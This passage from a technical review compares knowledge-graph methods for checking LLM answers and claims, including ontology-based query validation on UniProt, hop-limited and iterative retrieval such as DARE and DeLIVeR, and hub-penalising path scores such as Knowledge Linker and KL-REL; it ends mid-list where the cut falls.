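In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) used this measure on the annual reports of Volvo and Elekta. They compared an ontology written by hand from the Volvo report with ontologies that Gemini 2.5 Flash built separately for each report. Llama 4 Maverick's conformance on Elekta rose from 89.4% with the hand-written ontology to 100% with the automatic one. Even at 100% conformance, a small share of its triples (1.5%) had a subject that didn't appear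 in the source text, an error the conformance score doesn't measure.

The subject test is also hard to get right. For Gemini with the hand-written ontology, a search for exact wording failed to find 65.2% of subjects in the Volvo text. When a model reviewed the failed matches, the figure fell to 1.6%, because most of the apparent errors were rewordings.

Some evidence from question answering, not fact-checking, also suggests that a fixed schema does little for the final answers. Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, had five models build graphs from three documents on AI risk and then answer 42 questions. One version of each graph used seven entity types and six relations from a formal ontology, with rules on which types each relation could join. In the other, the model invented its own labels. Both versions improved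 every model's score from an automated judge, which used a five-point scale, and the differences between them were small. For example, gpt-oss-20b gained 0.46 points with the formal schema and 0.55 with its own, while Nemotron-30B gained 0.20 and 0.17.

### Selecting triples as evidence

A type check can also narrow the triples around an entity. To find out where Ada Holm was born, a system could keep only relations that run from a person to a place. That would remove her employer and awards, but it would keep *deathPlace* and *residence*, which have the same domain and range as *birthPlace*. The system would need another step to choose among the three relations, such as the relation matching in FactGenius.

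The filter also needs a rule for entities with no type. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) tests candidate answers against constraints that can be true, false or unknown. A candidate isn't rejected merely because a fact is missing, so Fjordvik would stay on the list. The paper reports that the constraints improve precision, and that the "unknown" value prevents the loss of correct candidates when the graph is incomplete. SHARP, from *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026), uses the schema earlier, to plan its search for evidence.

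### Checking answers: the UniProt study

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) is the most careful test of ontologies as checkers, though it tests database queries rather than natural-language claims. A language model receives a question, writes a query in SPARQL, a standard query language for knowledge graphs, and reports the result. Software then checks the query and the entities it matches against an ontology. If the check flags a problem, the model gets one more try.

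The main graph was the Swiss-Prot part of UniProt, a large protein database. Orzechowski and colleagues compared three sources of ontology:

- The *curated* ontology is the one UniProt publishes, used without changes.
- The *data-derived* ontology is a summary of which types each relation joins in the graph. It allows any pattern that occurs at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the *LLM-generated* ontologies from the same summary, plus some sample entities. For three of them, the researchers masked the names in the summary, so that the model could not simply recall UniProt's published ontology.

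Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, giving 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 contained a query that the software could check, and about 15.5% of those were wrong. The table adds two comparisons that use no ontology. One flags any query that returns no results, and the other asks the model to judge its own answer.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
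|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| LLM-generated, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% |
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

The curated ontology flagged roughly 100 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Random flags would have been right 15.5% of the time, and the ontology's flags were right only 1.6 percentage points more often (95% interval −2.3 to 6.3). The data-derived ontology was right more often when it flagged an answer, but it missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

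The poor flags did surprisingly little harm. Retries prompted by the curated check fixed 28 wrong answers and spoiled 5 correct ones, because the models usually kept a correct answer when asked to reconsider it. The model acting as judge found far more errors, but the retries it prompted fixed 40 answers and spoiled 83. How a model responds to a flag can matter more than how accurate the flag is. The wording of the message seemed to matter less, since telling the model which constraint had failed was not detectably better than asking it to check again.

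These models were also right most of the time, which makes any check look bad. On a separate set of human-written UniProt questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8% right. The curated check caught 34.3% of its wrong answers and wrongly flagged 11.7% of its correct ones, which is clearly better than chance. On similar questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, the check did no better than chance.

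### Faults that no type check found

Real errors are sparse, so Orzechowski and colleagues also damaged correct queries in known ways. They made 9,753 faulty queries that gave a different answer from the original, and kept 3,630 correct queries to measure false alarms. (The counts they list by type of fault don't add up to 9,753, so the overall catch rates may rest on a slightly different set.)

| Change to the query | Curated | Data-derived | LLM-generated, masked |
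|---|---|---|---|
| Use a name that isn't in the graph | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Swap in something of a different type | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap in another entity of the same type | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change the meaning, such as MIN to MAX | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No change (false alarms) | 15.0% | 9.7% | 1.2–1.3% |

The third row is the Stockholm error. The fourth covers 245 queries that use the same types but have a different meaning, for example because they count distinct items instead of all items. One LLM-generated ontology, written without masking, caught 25.7% of these changes of meaning. But it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries, so it was probably flagging many queries whether or not their meaning had changed. A language model given both the question and the query caught all 41 of the changes it was shown.

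The results in the first two rows are less impressive when compared with simply running the query. About 80% of those faulty queries returned nothing, which is already a sign of a problem. Across all the artificial faults, a rule that retries on empty results caught 79.2% with no false alarms, more than any single ontology caught. The same rule caught only 2.5% of the real wrong answers, because real mistakes almost always returned something plausible. A checker that does well on artificial faults may therefore add little in practice.

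Two annotators examined 64 real wrong answers that no check had flagged, from UniProt and three other graphs. They agreed that 21 came from queries that followed the wrong path through the graph and 13 from queries with the wrong filter or scope. In one wrong-path example, invented for the paper, a query that should find who founded Dublin returns people born there. In the library example, a query for where the architect died has the same types as one for where she was born.

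Type checks would have the same limitation in fact-checking, though the percentages from this study don't apply there. A system that rewrites a claim as triples, as ClaimPKG does, could run a type check on them. The check might show that the system had reversed a relation or linked a name to the wrong type of entity. It would rarely show that the claim was false, because most false claims involve entities of the right types. FactKG is an extreme case, since a type check could not detect its same-type swaps.

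### Where the false alarms came from

Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the curated ontology's tests one group at a time. The class membership tests alone caught 3.1% of real wrong answers and flagged 0.6% of correct ones. Adding the domain and range tests raised these rates to 8.0% and 8.8%, so the added flags fell on correct answers at least as often as on wrong ones. The last test, which required the ontology to declare every term in the query, raised the rates to 18.9% and 16.8%. The disjointness tests added no flags.

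The same two annotators reviewed 32 false alarms across the four public graphs. They agreed that 17 came from a term the ontology didn't declare and 11 from the closed-world reading, in which an entity fails because the graph doesn't state the required type. Every answer in the sample was correct.

The ontologies often didn't match the data in their graphs. UniProt's ontology defines the values of one relation, *maximum*, as decimal numbers, but all 139 are integers. Rhea's ontology leaves out four relations that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in its data. On Rhea, the curated check flagged between 23% and 63% of each model's correct answers, for the six models with enough correct answers to measure. A publisher could find these mismatches by comparing the ontology with a summary of the data before each release.

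The data-derived ontology avoids most of these false alarms, but the study's design gives it two advantages. It comes from the same graph that the queries run on, so it accepts any pattern that occurs there at least five times, even if it is a mistake. The researchers also used its map of which types and relations occur together to create the type swaps, so nearly all the swaps produced patterns that this ontology doesn't contain. Its large lead over the curated ontology on type swaps came from swaps that moved four steps across the map. For two-step swaps, the difference was 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

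Real answers give a fairer comparison on the second point, because nobody designed their errors around the map. On those answers, the data-derived ontology still raised far fewer false alarms, but it also caught fewer errors. The evidence supports using it when false alarms are a serious problem, but doesn't show that it is the better detector overall.

An ontology can also go in the prompt, where it helped some models much more than the retries did. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7% of the UniProt questions correctly with no ontology, 44.4% with the curated one and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 95% and 96% in all three conditions. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology than with the curated one, though this advantage did not carry over to Rhea. Using the same ontology for the prompt and the check may be a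 mistake. The curated check caught fewer errors when the curated ontology was also in the prompt, presumably because the models had already avoided the mistakes it could detect.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, argue that a graph is valuable mainly because software can formally check an answer against it, and less because it improves retrieval. Their question-answering system retrieves triples up to three hops away, has a language model write an answer, then turns the answer into triples and looks each one up in the graph. If a triple is missing or breaks one of seven SHACL rules, the system replies "I don't know".

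The main test used questions about rivers in the United States, with a graph of 118,047 triples drawn mostly from DBpedia. One rule requires every tributary to be a river, and another requires a river's source to be higher than its mouth. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of the questions correctly from memory. It reached 89.5% with passages retrieved by embedding, and the graph system with validation reached 89.1%. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, the graph system scored 89.0%.

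The scores for passage and graph retrieval are close, but each comes from a single run, on 23,781 questions for passages and 16,626 for the graph. The passage count exceeds the 17,726 questions the dataset is supposed to contain. These results are not enough to conclude that the two kinds of retrieval are equally good.

Validation allowed the system to decline to answer, which is useful for a fact-checker. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that every answer the system let through was correct, and that it never declined when the graph supported the claim. If so, the other 11% of questions ended in "I don't know". The passage system had no way to decline, so its failures were wrong answers.

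However, the perfect score for declining is almost automatic. The system declines when a triple isn't in the graph, and the score counts a refusal as appropriate when the graph doesn't entail the claim. These conditions are nearly the same in a system that only looks up single triples. The SHACL rules seem to have contributed little. The system rejected only 50% of the triples that broke a rule, and the paper doesn't explain how a fixed rule could miss the other half. Under the published formula, refusing a triple that was in the graph but broke a rule would have lowered the score, so the perfect score must come almost entirely from the lookup.

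The experiment also can't separate the effect of validation from that of retrieval, because it includes neither graph retrieval without validation nor validation of answers written from passages. Validating answers written from passages could work just as well, since the lookup doesn't depend on where the model found its answer.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the graph and the step that turns answers into triples. A language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, so the system could approve another model's guess. The evaluation also assumes perfect triple extraction, which is optimistic given the linking errors in MedRAGChecker. Because the system validates one triple at a time, it can't confirm a fact that follows only from several triples together. For example, it would return "I don't know" in place of an answer stating that Ada Holm was born in Norway.

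## How many hops to retrieve, and when the neighbourhood overwhelms the model

Once a system has linked the entities in a claim to the graph, the next choice is how far to search from them. A search that stops too early misses part of the evidence, as the one-hop search missed Ada Holm's birthplace. But each further hop can multiply the number of triples, and most of the new ones are irrelevant to the claim.

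### How fast a neighbourhood grows

Suppose every entity has d triples and the graph has no loops, so each entity can be reached by only one route. The first hop collects d triples. Each of these leads to a new entity with d − 1 triples that the search has not yet collected, so the second hop adds d(d − 1), the third adds d(d − 1)², and so on. The total within k hops is:

d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(k−1) = d((d − 1)^k − 1) / (d − 2)

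Here are the totals for d = 20, at FactKG's average of 13 tokens per triple:

| Hops | Triples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 260 |
| 2 | 400 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 7,620 | 99,000 |

The token counts depend on how the system writes the triples. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) found that 50 triples took an average of 644 tokens as simple sentences, also about 13 per triple. The same triples took 2,383 tokens in N-Triples, a format that spells out a web address for every entity and relation. At the N-Triples rate, the three-hop neighbourhood would need about 363,000 tokens.

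Real graphs have loops, which make neighbourhoods smaller than the formula predicts. They also have *hubs*, entities with very many triples, such as countries, which can make neighbourhoods far larger. If a graph has 100,000 ordinary entities with ten triples each and ten hubs with 10,000 each, and the triples join entities at random, about one triple in eleven leads to a hub. An ordinary entity then has roughly one hub among its ten neighbours, and its two-hop neighbourhood contains about 9,200 triples on average, while the formula with d = 10 gives 100.

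In the library example, the hub is Norway. Suppose the graph has 20 triples for the library and 50,000 for Norway. One hop from both entities returns about 50,000 triples, or 650,000 tokens, and still leaves out Holm's birthplace. Searching two hops from the library would return far fewer triples, about 400, and a lookup could then check whether any place among them has a triple that leads to Norway. This amounts to searching for a path between the two entities, which the next section covers.

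Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LogosKG*, measured neighbourhoods in two medical graphs. Their version of UMLS, a large collection of medical concepts, has 407,000 entities and 3.4 million triples. They say a high-degree concept has about 33,000 direct neighbours on average, and they estimate that two hops from one can involve over a billion triples. That is about 300 times the number of triples in the graph, so it can't be a count of distinct triples. It is close to 33,000 squared, which would assume that every neighbour is also a high-degree concept. Two hops can reach at most the graph's 3.4 million triples, but even those would take about 44 million tokens.

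In PrimeKG, a graph centred on diseases, the average patient note led to 215 candidate diagnoses within two hops and 42,533 within five. PrimeKG describes only 17,080 diseases, so the five-hop figure must include repeats or entities other than diseases.

Getting a verifier to process all these triples is harder than retrieving them, which takes little time with suitable software. Cheng and colleagues' program retrieved five-hop neighbourhoods in about a tenth of a second on a graphics processor, but the widely used database Neo4j exceeded a six-second limit on 95% of three-hop queries.

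The right number of hops also depends on the graph. For the same two sets of patient cases, UMLS mostly connected the patient's findings to the correct diagnosis within one or two hops, while some connections in PrimeKG took four or five. A two-hop limit chosen for UMLS could therefore miss some of the connections in PrimeKG.

### Why one hop worked well on FactKG

An influential early result suggested that a simple one-hop search was enough. Opsahl (2024), in *Fact or Fiction?*, trained BERT on FactKG with three kinds of graph evidence and compared them with no evidence at all:

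| Evidence | All claims | One-hop claims | Existence claims | Multi-hop claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.99% | 67.71% | 62.51% | 73.28% |
| *Direct*: triples that join two entities named in the claim | 79.64% | 80.24% | 59.05% | 77.62% |
| *Contextual*: direct triples, plus those around a named entity whose relation appears in the claim | 80.25% | 81.20% | 61.05% | 77.04% |
| *Single-step*: every triple within one hop | 93.49% | 97.40% | 97.31% | 80.32% |

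The two narrower searches often found nothing. The direct search returned evidence for only 49.0% of the training and validation claims, and the contextual search for 62.5%. Existence claims are one clear example of the problem, since they name only one entity and the direct search needs two.

Opsahl concluded that BERT could ignore irrelevant triples without a complex retrieval step. This is a fair conclusion for a model trained on most of FactKG, but he didn't test retrieval beyond one hop. Compared with no evidence, one-hop evidence raised accuracy by nearly 30 points on one-hop claims but only 7 points on multi-hop claims. He suggested that larger neighbourhoods might help with multi-hop claims.

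A one-hop search can retrieve the evidence for some multi-hop claims. When a claim names two entities, searching one hop from each finds any chain of two triples between them, as in the claim about the ship AIDAstella. The search misses the middle of chains only when they have three or more triples, as in the library claim.

### Training on ten triples instead of the whole neighbourhood

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether BERT would learn better from less evidence. The training neighbourhoods averaged 760 tokens, but the median was only 489, so a minority of very large ones pulled up the average. The comparison described earlier, between neighbourhoods cut off at 512 tokens and ten random triples, was part of a larger experiment. Each model in it trained on the same 9,645 claims:

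| Evidence during training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every one-hop triple, cut off at 512 tokens | 52.70% |
| Ten triples at random from the whole neighbourhood | 73.48% |
| Ten at random from a shortlist of up to 24 | 74.97% |
| The ten that best match the claim's wording | 77.54% |
| Ten ranked by GPT-4.1-mini and by wording | 78.85% |

Triples were shortlisted by word overlap, with rules that always kept certain relations, such as birth dates and spouses. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each shortlisted triple separately, and the final ranking weighted the model's score at 0.7 and word overlap at 0.3. This method required up to 24 model calls per claim and scored 1.3 points higher than the wording method. Most of the improvement came from using ten triples, regardless of how they were chosen.

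Shorter evidence helped the models learn, but these scores don't show that a verifier does better when it reads ten triples instead of fifty at test time. Upadhyay and colleagues tested all five models with the full one-hop evidence, cut off at 512 tokens. When they also reduced the test evidence to ten selected triples, the model trained on selected triples scored 76.00%, slightly below its 78.85% with the full evidence.

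The model trained on full neighbourhoods seems to have learned very little. Its best result was 95.03% on claims in which an entity or value had been swapped. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the triples needed for these claims tend to come before the cut-off. A simpler explanation is that the model almost always answered "refuted". The precision and recall they report for another BERT model imply that about 96% of these claims are refuted, so this strategy would score about 95% on them. It would also score close to the model's 52.70% on the whole test set.

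BERT reached 92.68% accuracy when trained on all 86,367 training claims, so high accuracy is possible despite the cut-off. About 49% of the test inputs fit within the limit. Even if BERT got all of those right, it must also have been right on at least 85.6% of the inputs that lost evidence.

The gap between 52.70% and 92.68% can't be attributed to the number of claims alone. The full run also used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, which gave BERT about 36 times as many updates per pass through its data, and the small training set had a different mix of claim types. Upadhyay and colleagues did not train on all the claims with ten selected triples each, so the experiment can't show whether selection still helps when training data is plentiful.

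### One-hop evidence with a general language model

The same paper tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 300 FactKG claims, without training them for the task. Each model judged every claim twice, first from memory and then with all the one-hop triples. The neighbourhoods averaged 36.7 triples, compared with an average of 52.5 in the full test set, so this was a fairly mild test of the effect of large neighbourhoods.

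| Claims (number) | GPT-4o-mini, memory | GPT-4o-mini, graph | GPT-4.1-mini, memory | GPT-4.1-mini, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (300) | 71.67% | 84.33% | 74.67% | 84.00% |
| Existence (70) | 57.14% | 91.43% | 65.71% | 88.57% |
| Swapped entity or value (132) | 87.12% | 80.30% | 87.12% | 90.15% |
| Multi-hop (89) | 67.42% | 77.53% | 73.03% | 73.03% |
| Several facts combined (99) | 86.87% | 84.85% | 82.83% | 87.88% |
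| Negation (92) | 66.30% | 76.09% | 70.65% | 82.61% |

A claim can belong to more than one type. The overall gains were statistically significant for both models, but existence claims were the only type with a significant change.

One-hop evidence suits existence claims well because the verifier only has to check whether the entity has a triple with the right relation. The labels for these claims also depend heavily on what DBpedia records. Given the claim that Keith Haring had a predecessor, the model, working from memory, reasonably took "predecessor" to mean an artistic influence, but the label depended on whether DBpedia had a *predecessor* triple for him.

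On multi-hop claims, the evidence corrected nine of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and made nine correct ones wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the one-hop evidence may have lacked the middle facts, or that the model may have failed to connect facts that were there. They didn't record which claims had complete evidence or try a second hop, so either explanation is possible. GPT-4o-mini gained ten points on the same claims, which suggests that at least some of the evidence was useful, though a gain of that size could be due to chance.

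With graph evidence, GPT-4.1-mini was right on 93.79% of refuted claims but only 69.92% of supported ones. It labelled 37 of the 123 supported claims as refuted, which made up more than three-quarters of its errors. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that noticing a fact's absence is easier than confirming its presence. But the model had only two verdicts available, so "refuted" was the natural choice if the evidence offered too little support, perhaps because the search had stopped after one hop.

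### DARE: expanding one round at a time

A system doesn't have to choose the number of hops in advance. *DARE* searches in rounds and uses the language model Qwen3-8B for every step that needs judgement:

1. It collects every triple next to the current entities.
2. The model selects the triples most relevant to the claim.
3. Using all the evidence selected so far, the model argues that the claim is true and that it is false, and gives each side a confidence from 0 to 1.
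4. If the highest confidence so far on one side exceeds the other's by at least 0.5, the model gives a verdict. Otherwise the system adds the entities in the selected triples and starts another round, up to a limit of five.

For the library claim, the first round should find Ada Holm, the second her birthplace, and the third the country that Bergen is in. Suppose the search starts from the library alone, each entity has 20 triples, and the model keeps three new triples per round. The model would then choose from about 20 triples in the first round, 80 in the second and 140 in the third, compared with 7,620 in the full three-hop neighbourhood.

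The saving disappears if one of the entities is a hub. The claim names Norway, so the system would also collect Norway's 50,000 triples in every round. The paper acknowledges that hubs "could introduce overhead" but notes that the selection step protects the later steps. But the selector is also a language model reading a list, so a list too long for the verifier may well be too long for the selector.

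On FactKG, *DARE* scored 88.12% overall without training on the dataset, and 77.28% on multi-hop claims, its weakest type. Opsahl's BERT scored higher on multi-hop claims, at 80.32% with one-hop evidence, but it had trained on tens of thousands of FactKG claims. *DARE*'s prompt also tells the model to rely on its own knowledge when the retrieved facts are irrelevant, so not every correct verdict came from the graph.

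The paper reports what happened when parts of the system were removed or the number of rounds changed:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system, up to five rounds | 88.12% |
| Up to six rounds | 87.96% |
| Up to three rounds | 80.60% |
| No selection of relevant triples | 72.21% |
| One round only | 70.11% |
| No separate arguments for and against | 63.20% |

The largest loss came from giving the model only one side to argue, not from retrieval. With one side, the model was too ready to accept claims as supported. The loss from six rounds is about 15 claims out of 9,041, too few to support the paper's suggestion that a sixth round adds noise.

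The shorter search distance can't explain all of the 18-point loss from using a single round. Multi-hop claims make up 21% of the test set, and getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 16 points. The extra rounds must also help with other claims, perhaps because the model gets another chance to select a triple it passed over.

The paper's example fits this explanation. The claim is that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where one of the languages is French. In the first round, the system finds that he was born in Canada, and its confidences are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. It then adds Canada to its entities, finds that French is spoken there, and ends with 0.95 for and 0.10 against. But the claim already names Canada and French, so a one-hop search should have returned the triple linking them in the first round.

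Other systems also expand selectively. *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) uses a tree search for question answering rather than fact-checking. A language model steers the search towards entities that look relevant to the question, so the system can skip the rest.

### DeLIVeR: searching by question

*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) avoids setting a number of hops in another way. A language model called the planner writes four to eight questions about the claim. For each question, the system searches the whole graph for the entity or triple with the most similar embedding. A second model reads the results and gives a verdict of true, false or not enough information. The amount of evidence depends on the number of questions, and the system leaves out a hub's other triples unless they match a question.

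The planner writes eight sets of questions for each claim, and training rewards the sets that score above the average of the eight. Variety, such as whether the questions cover who, when and where, counts for 60% of the score, the accuracy of the retrieved evidence for 25%, and correct formatting for 15%.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the retrieval as multi-hop, but the method doesn't follow triples from one entity to the next. The planner writes all its questions before receiving any evidence. For the library claim, its questions could be "Who designed the Riverside Library?" and "Where was that architect born?" The second question would have to match (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen) without containing "Ada Holm" or "Bergen". *DARE* can use evidence from one round to search in the next, which suits this kind of claim better.

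The main experiment on retrieval size varied the number of questions. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on FEVER and on two sets of political claims:

| Questions | LIAR | FEVER | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.15 | 82.16 | 76.25 |
| 4 | 83.73 | 84.57 | 79.70 |
| 8 | 82.97 | 83.89 | 79.00 |
| 16 | 82.21 | 83.17 | 78.35 |

Cutting the number of questions from four to two lowered performance by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while raising it to sixteen lowered performance by only about 1.5. Too little evidence did more harm than too much, at least over this range. The comparison favours four questions, though, because the planner's training rewarded sets of four to eight and its prompt template specifies four.

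Nguyen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong verdicts on PolitiFact. In 48% of them, the retrieved evidence didn't match the questions well, and in 34% the questions missed an important part of the claim. Another 16% had irrelevant questions and 14% had redundant ones, with some errors having more than one cause. Most of these failures seem to come from missing evidence rather than too much of it.

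This may be partly because the graphs are small and sparse. GPT-4 extracted them from each dataset's own evidence texts, and they average 3.2 triples per entity. By the formula above, three hops would retrieve only about 26 triples, so DBpedia would be a much harder test.

### How many irrelevant triples are too many?

*DARE*'s accuracy fell by 15.9 points when the model no longer selected relevant triples. The loss could come from irrelevant triples distracting the verifier, from evidence that didn't fit in its context, or from both, because the selection step also limits how far the search spreads. As the paper describes the algorithm, each round without this step would add every neighbouring entity. Five rounds would then retrieve the full five-hop neighbourhood, which is about 2.75 million triples at 20 per entity. Qwen3-8B could not have read them all, and the paper doesn't explain what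 it read instead.

Canedo tested distraction more directly, in question answering over Wikidata. Each question came with a reference database query that leads to the correct answer. He used this query to extract the triples, so he could control whether a set contained the *answer path*, the triples that the query follows to the answer. He scored each answer by F1 on the words it shares with the correct one. With the path present, scores stayed between 0.730 and 0.752 whether the model read the path alone or up to 200 triples, and the differences were not statistically significant. In another test, with 50 triples in each prompt, replacing every triple outside the path with facts about an unrelated question changed the score by only 0.003.

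Losing the path did far more harm. When Canedo replaced the whole set with triples for another question, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under a prompt that allowed only the given facts, and from 0.627 to 0.231 under one that also allowed the model's own knowledge. He concludes that a system with limited resources should use them to make sure the path is included, even if irrelevant triples come with it.

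This is good evidence against trimming a moderately sized neighbourhood too hard, but it is limited as a guide to fact-checking. The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, whereas a fact-checker may need three facts out of thousands. Even 200 triples is only half of the two-hop neighbourhood in the formula's example. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also much stronger than Qwen3-8B. Fact-checking also differs from question answering because a fact-checker must often decide what a missing triple means, rather than find an answer.

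*HyGRAIL* (2026) is closer to fact-checking because its task is to judge whether a proposed scientific link between two entities is plausible. With two small Qwen3 models, adding more graph evidence did not always improve the judgements. Evidence from both ends of the link worked much better than evidence from one end, so where a system searches matters as well as how much it retrieves.

A large neighbourhood can overwhelm a small model. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict diagnoses from patient notes, adding entities from a knowledge graph to each note. With UMLS as the graph, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.242 when given entities exactly one hop away, 0.149 when given all entities up to two hops away, and 0.077 when given all entities up to three hops away. The other combinations of model and graph also did much worse beyond one hop.

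In another experiment, though, searching further helped on one of the two datasets. The models first proposed diagnoses without the graph, and the system kept only those within k hops of the patient's findings. It then offered the models other nearby diseases to choose from. Results on that dataset generally improved as k rose towards five, partly because a larger k filters out fewer correct diagnoses.

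In that first step, the software only checks whether each proposed diagnosis is in a large neighbourhood, so the model doesn't have to read it. A fact-checker could handle the library claim similarly, by searching three hops for a connection to Norway and showing the verifier only the triples that form it.

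## Shortest paths as chains of evidence

The evidence for the library claim is a chain of three triples, called an *evidence path*, that connects the two entities in the claim. If a system searches for this path instead of collecting everything around each entity, the verifier has far less to read. The library's path takes about 40 tokens, compared with 99,000 for the three-hop neighbourhood in the earlier example.

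The standard method is *two-sided breadth-first search*. Software keeps one set of entities reached from the library and another reached from Norway, and each round extends one of the sets by a hop. When an entity appears in both sets, the software traces the triples back to each end to form the path. With 20 triples per entity, searching two hops from one end and one hop from the other means reading 420 triples, compared with 7,620 for searching three hops from one end.

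Because Norway is a hub, a good implementation would extend the search only from the library's side and finish with a lookup, as described earlier. The search uses no tokens because the language model receives only the finished path.

### When the shortest path proves nothing

Breadth-first search counts hops and ignores what the triples state. Suppose the graph also contains these two:

- (Riverside Library, continent, Europe)
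- (Norway, continent, Europe)

These two triples join the library to Norway through Europe in two steps, so the search stops before it finds the three-step path through Ada Holm. The path through Europe would be the same if Holm had been born in Brazil. A verifier that received only these two triples would have none of the evidence it needed.

The search could return several short paths instead of one, but a hub like Europe creates so many that the useful one may be far down the list.

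### Knowledge Linker: a penalty for hubs

Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, proposed a score that penalises paths through hubs. Their method, now known as Knowledge Linker, checks a single triple by scoring the paths between its subject and object:

W = 1 / (1 + Σ log k(v))

The sum runs over the entities between the two ends, and k(v) is an entity's *degree*, the number of triples it appears in. The claim's score is the highest W of any path. With natural logarithms and some invented degrees, the two library paths compare like this:

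| Path from the library to Norway | Degrees in between | Sum of logs | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Ada Holm and Bergen | 10 and 500 | 8.52 | 0.105 |
| Through Europe | 100,000 | 11.51 | 0.080 |

The longer path wins because its entities are more specific. Adding the logarithms of degrees is equivalent to multiplying the degrees, so the longer path wins as long as Holm's degree times Bergen's (5,000) is below Europe's. If Holm had been born in a city with more than 10,000 triples, the Europe path would win again, although the claim would be just as true.

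W also does not depend on which relations the path contains. If the graph recorded that Holm *died* in Bergen and gave no birthplace, the path would still score 0.105.

A direct link between two entities has no other entities in between, so it scores 1. Ciampaglia and colleagues therefore removed each triple from the graph before scoring it. Otherwise they would have been testing whether software can look up a stored fact. A fact-checker in practical use should keep the triple, since it is the best evidence available. But Knowledge Linker gives any direct link the top score, whatever the relation, so a record that Holm died in Bergen would fully support the claim that she was born there.

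The graph in their experiments came from DBpedia and had 3 million entities and about 23 million links. They measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, a measure known as AUROC, on which guessing gets 50%. The results were 95% for the directors of Oscar-winning films, 98% for presidents' spouses, 100% for US state capitals and 95% for national capitals. (The original article printed 61% for state capitals, and a *Correction* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) replaced it.)

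These tests were fairly easy. The false statements about state capitals paired each state with the capitals of other states, never with another of its own cities (as in "Chicago is the capital of Illinois"), so a method could score 100% by recognising which cities are in which states. On statements taken from Wikipedia's text, the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.17 for people's degrees and 0.09 for the institutions they attended or worked at.

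### KL-REL: a preference for related relations

Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, extended the method to take relations into account. Their version, KL-REL, scores a path like this:

S′ = 1 / (Σ log k(v) / u(r, p) + 1 / u(r_last, p))

Here p is the relation in the claim, r is the relation that leads to each intermediate entity, and r_last is the last relation on the path. The similarity u ranges from 0 to 1. To calculate it, the software counts how often each pair of relations meets at the same entity, gives less weight to relations that meet almost every other relation, and compares the resulting weighted counts for the two relations. So two relations are similar if they tend to meet the same other relations.

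Take the simpler claim that Ada Holm was born in Norway, and suppose the similarities to *birthPlace* are 0.8 for *deathPlace*, 0.5 for *country* and 0.3 for *employer*:

| Path from Holm to Norway | Knowledge Linker | KL-REL |
|---|---|---|
| *employer*, a firm of degree 50, *country* | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| *birthPlace*, Bergen, *country* | 0.139 | 0.122 |
| *deathPlace*, Bergen, *country* | 0.139 | 0.102 |

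Knowledge Linker ranks the path through her employer first, because the firm has fewer triples than Bergen. KL-REL ranks the path through her birthplace first, but the path through her place of death scores almost as high. If the graph had no birthplace for her, that path would rank first and support the claim nearly as strongly.

Shiralkar and colleagues compared the two methods on DBpedia. KL-REL raised the average AUROC from 89.80% to 94.47% on eight sets of constructed claims, and from 86.65% to 91.63% on six sets based on real text. Most of the improvement came from a few sets. On the set about people's academic degrees, the score rose from 62.32% to 86.44%, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on the real-text sets. On birthplaces it rose by less than half a point. A baseline that ignored paths and used only the number of links each entity has scored 91.51% on the academic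 set, so KL-REL's biggest gain is not strong evidence for path search.

They also tested Knowledge Stream, which combines several paths. On average it did best with exactly two paths, and adding more lowered its score. This isn't a general rule, since on the real data alone it did slightly worse with two paths than with no limit.

### Filling in missing paths from text

No scoring formula helps if the graph lacks the triples that make up the path. Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, in *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, a paper from the Semantic Web conference ESWC 2026, tried to fill such gaps with triples extracted from Wikipedia. Their system, ShallKnow, works in four steps:

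1. It collects the Wikipedia article on each entity in the claims, plus the articles that these link to.
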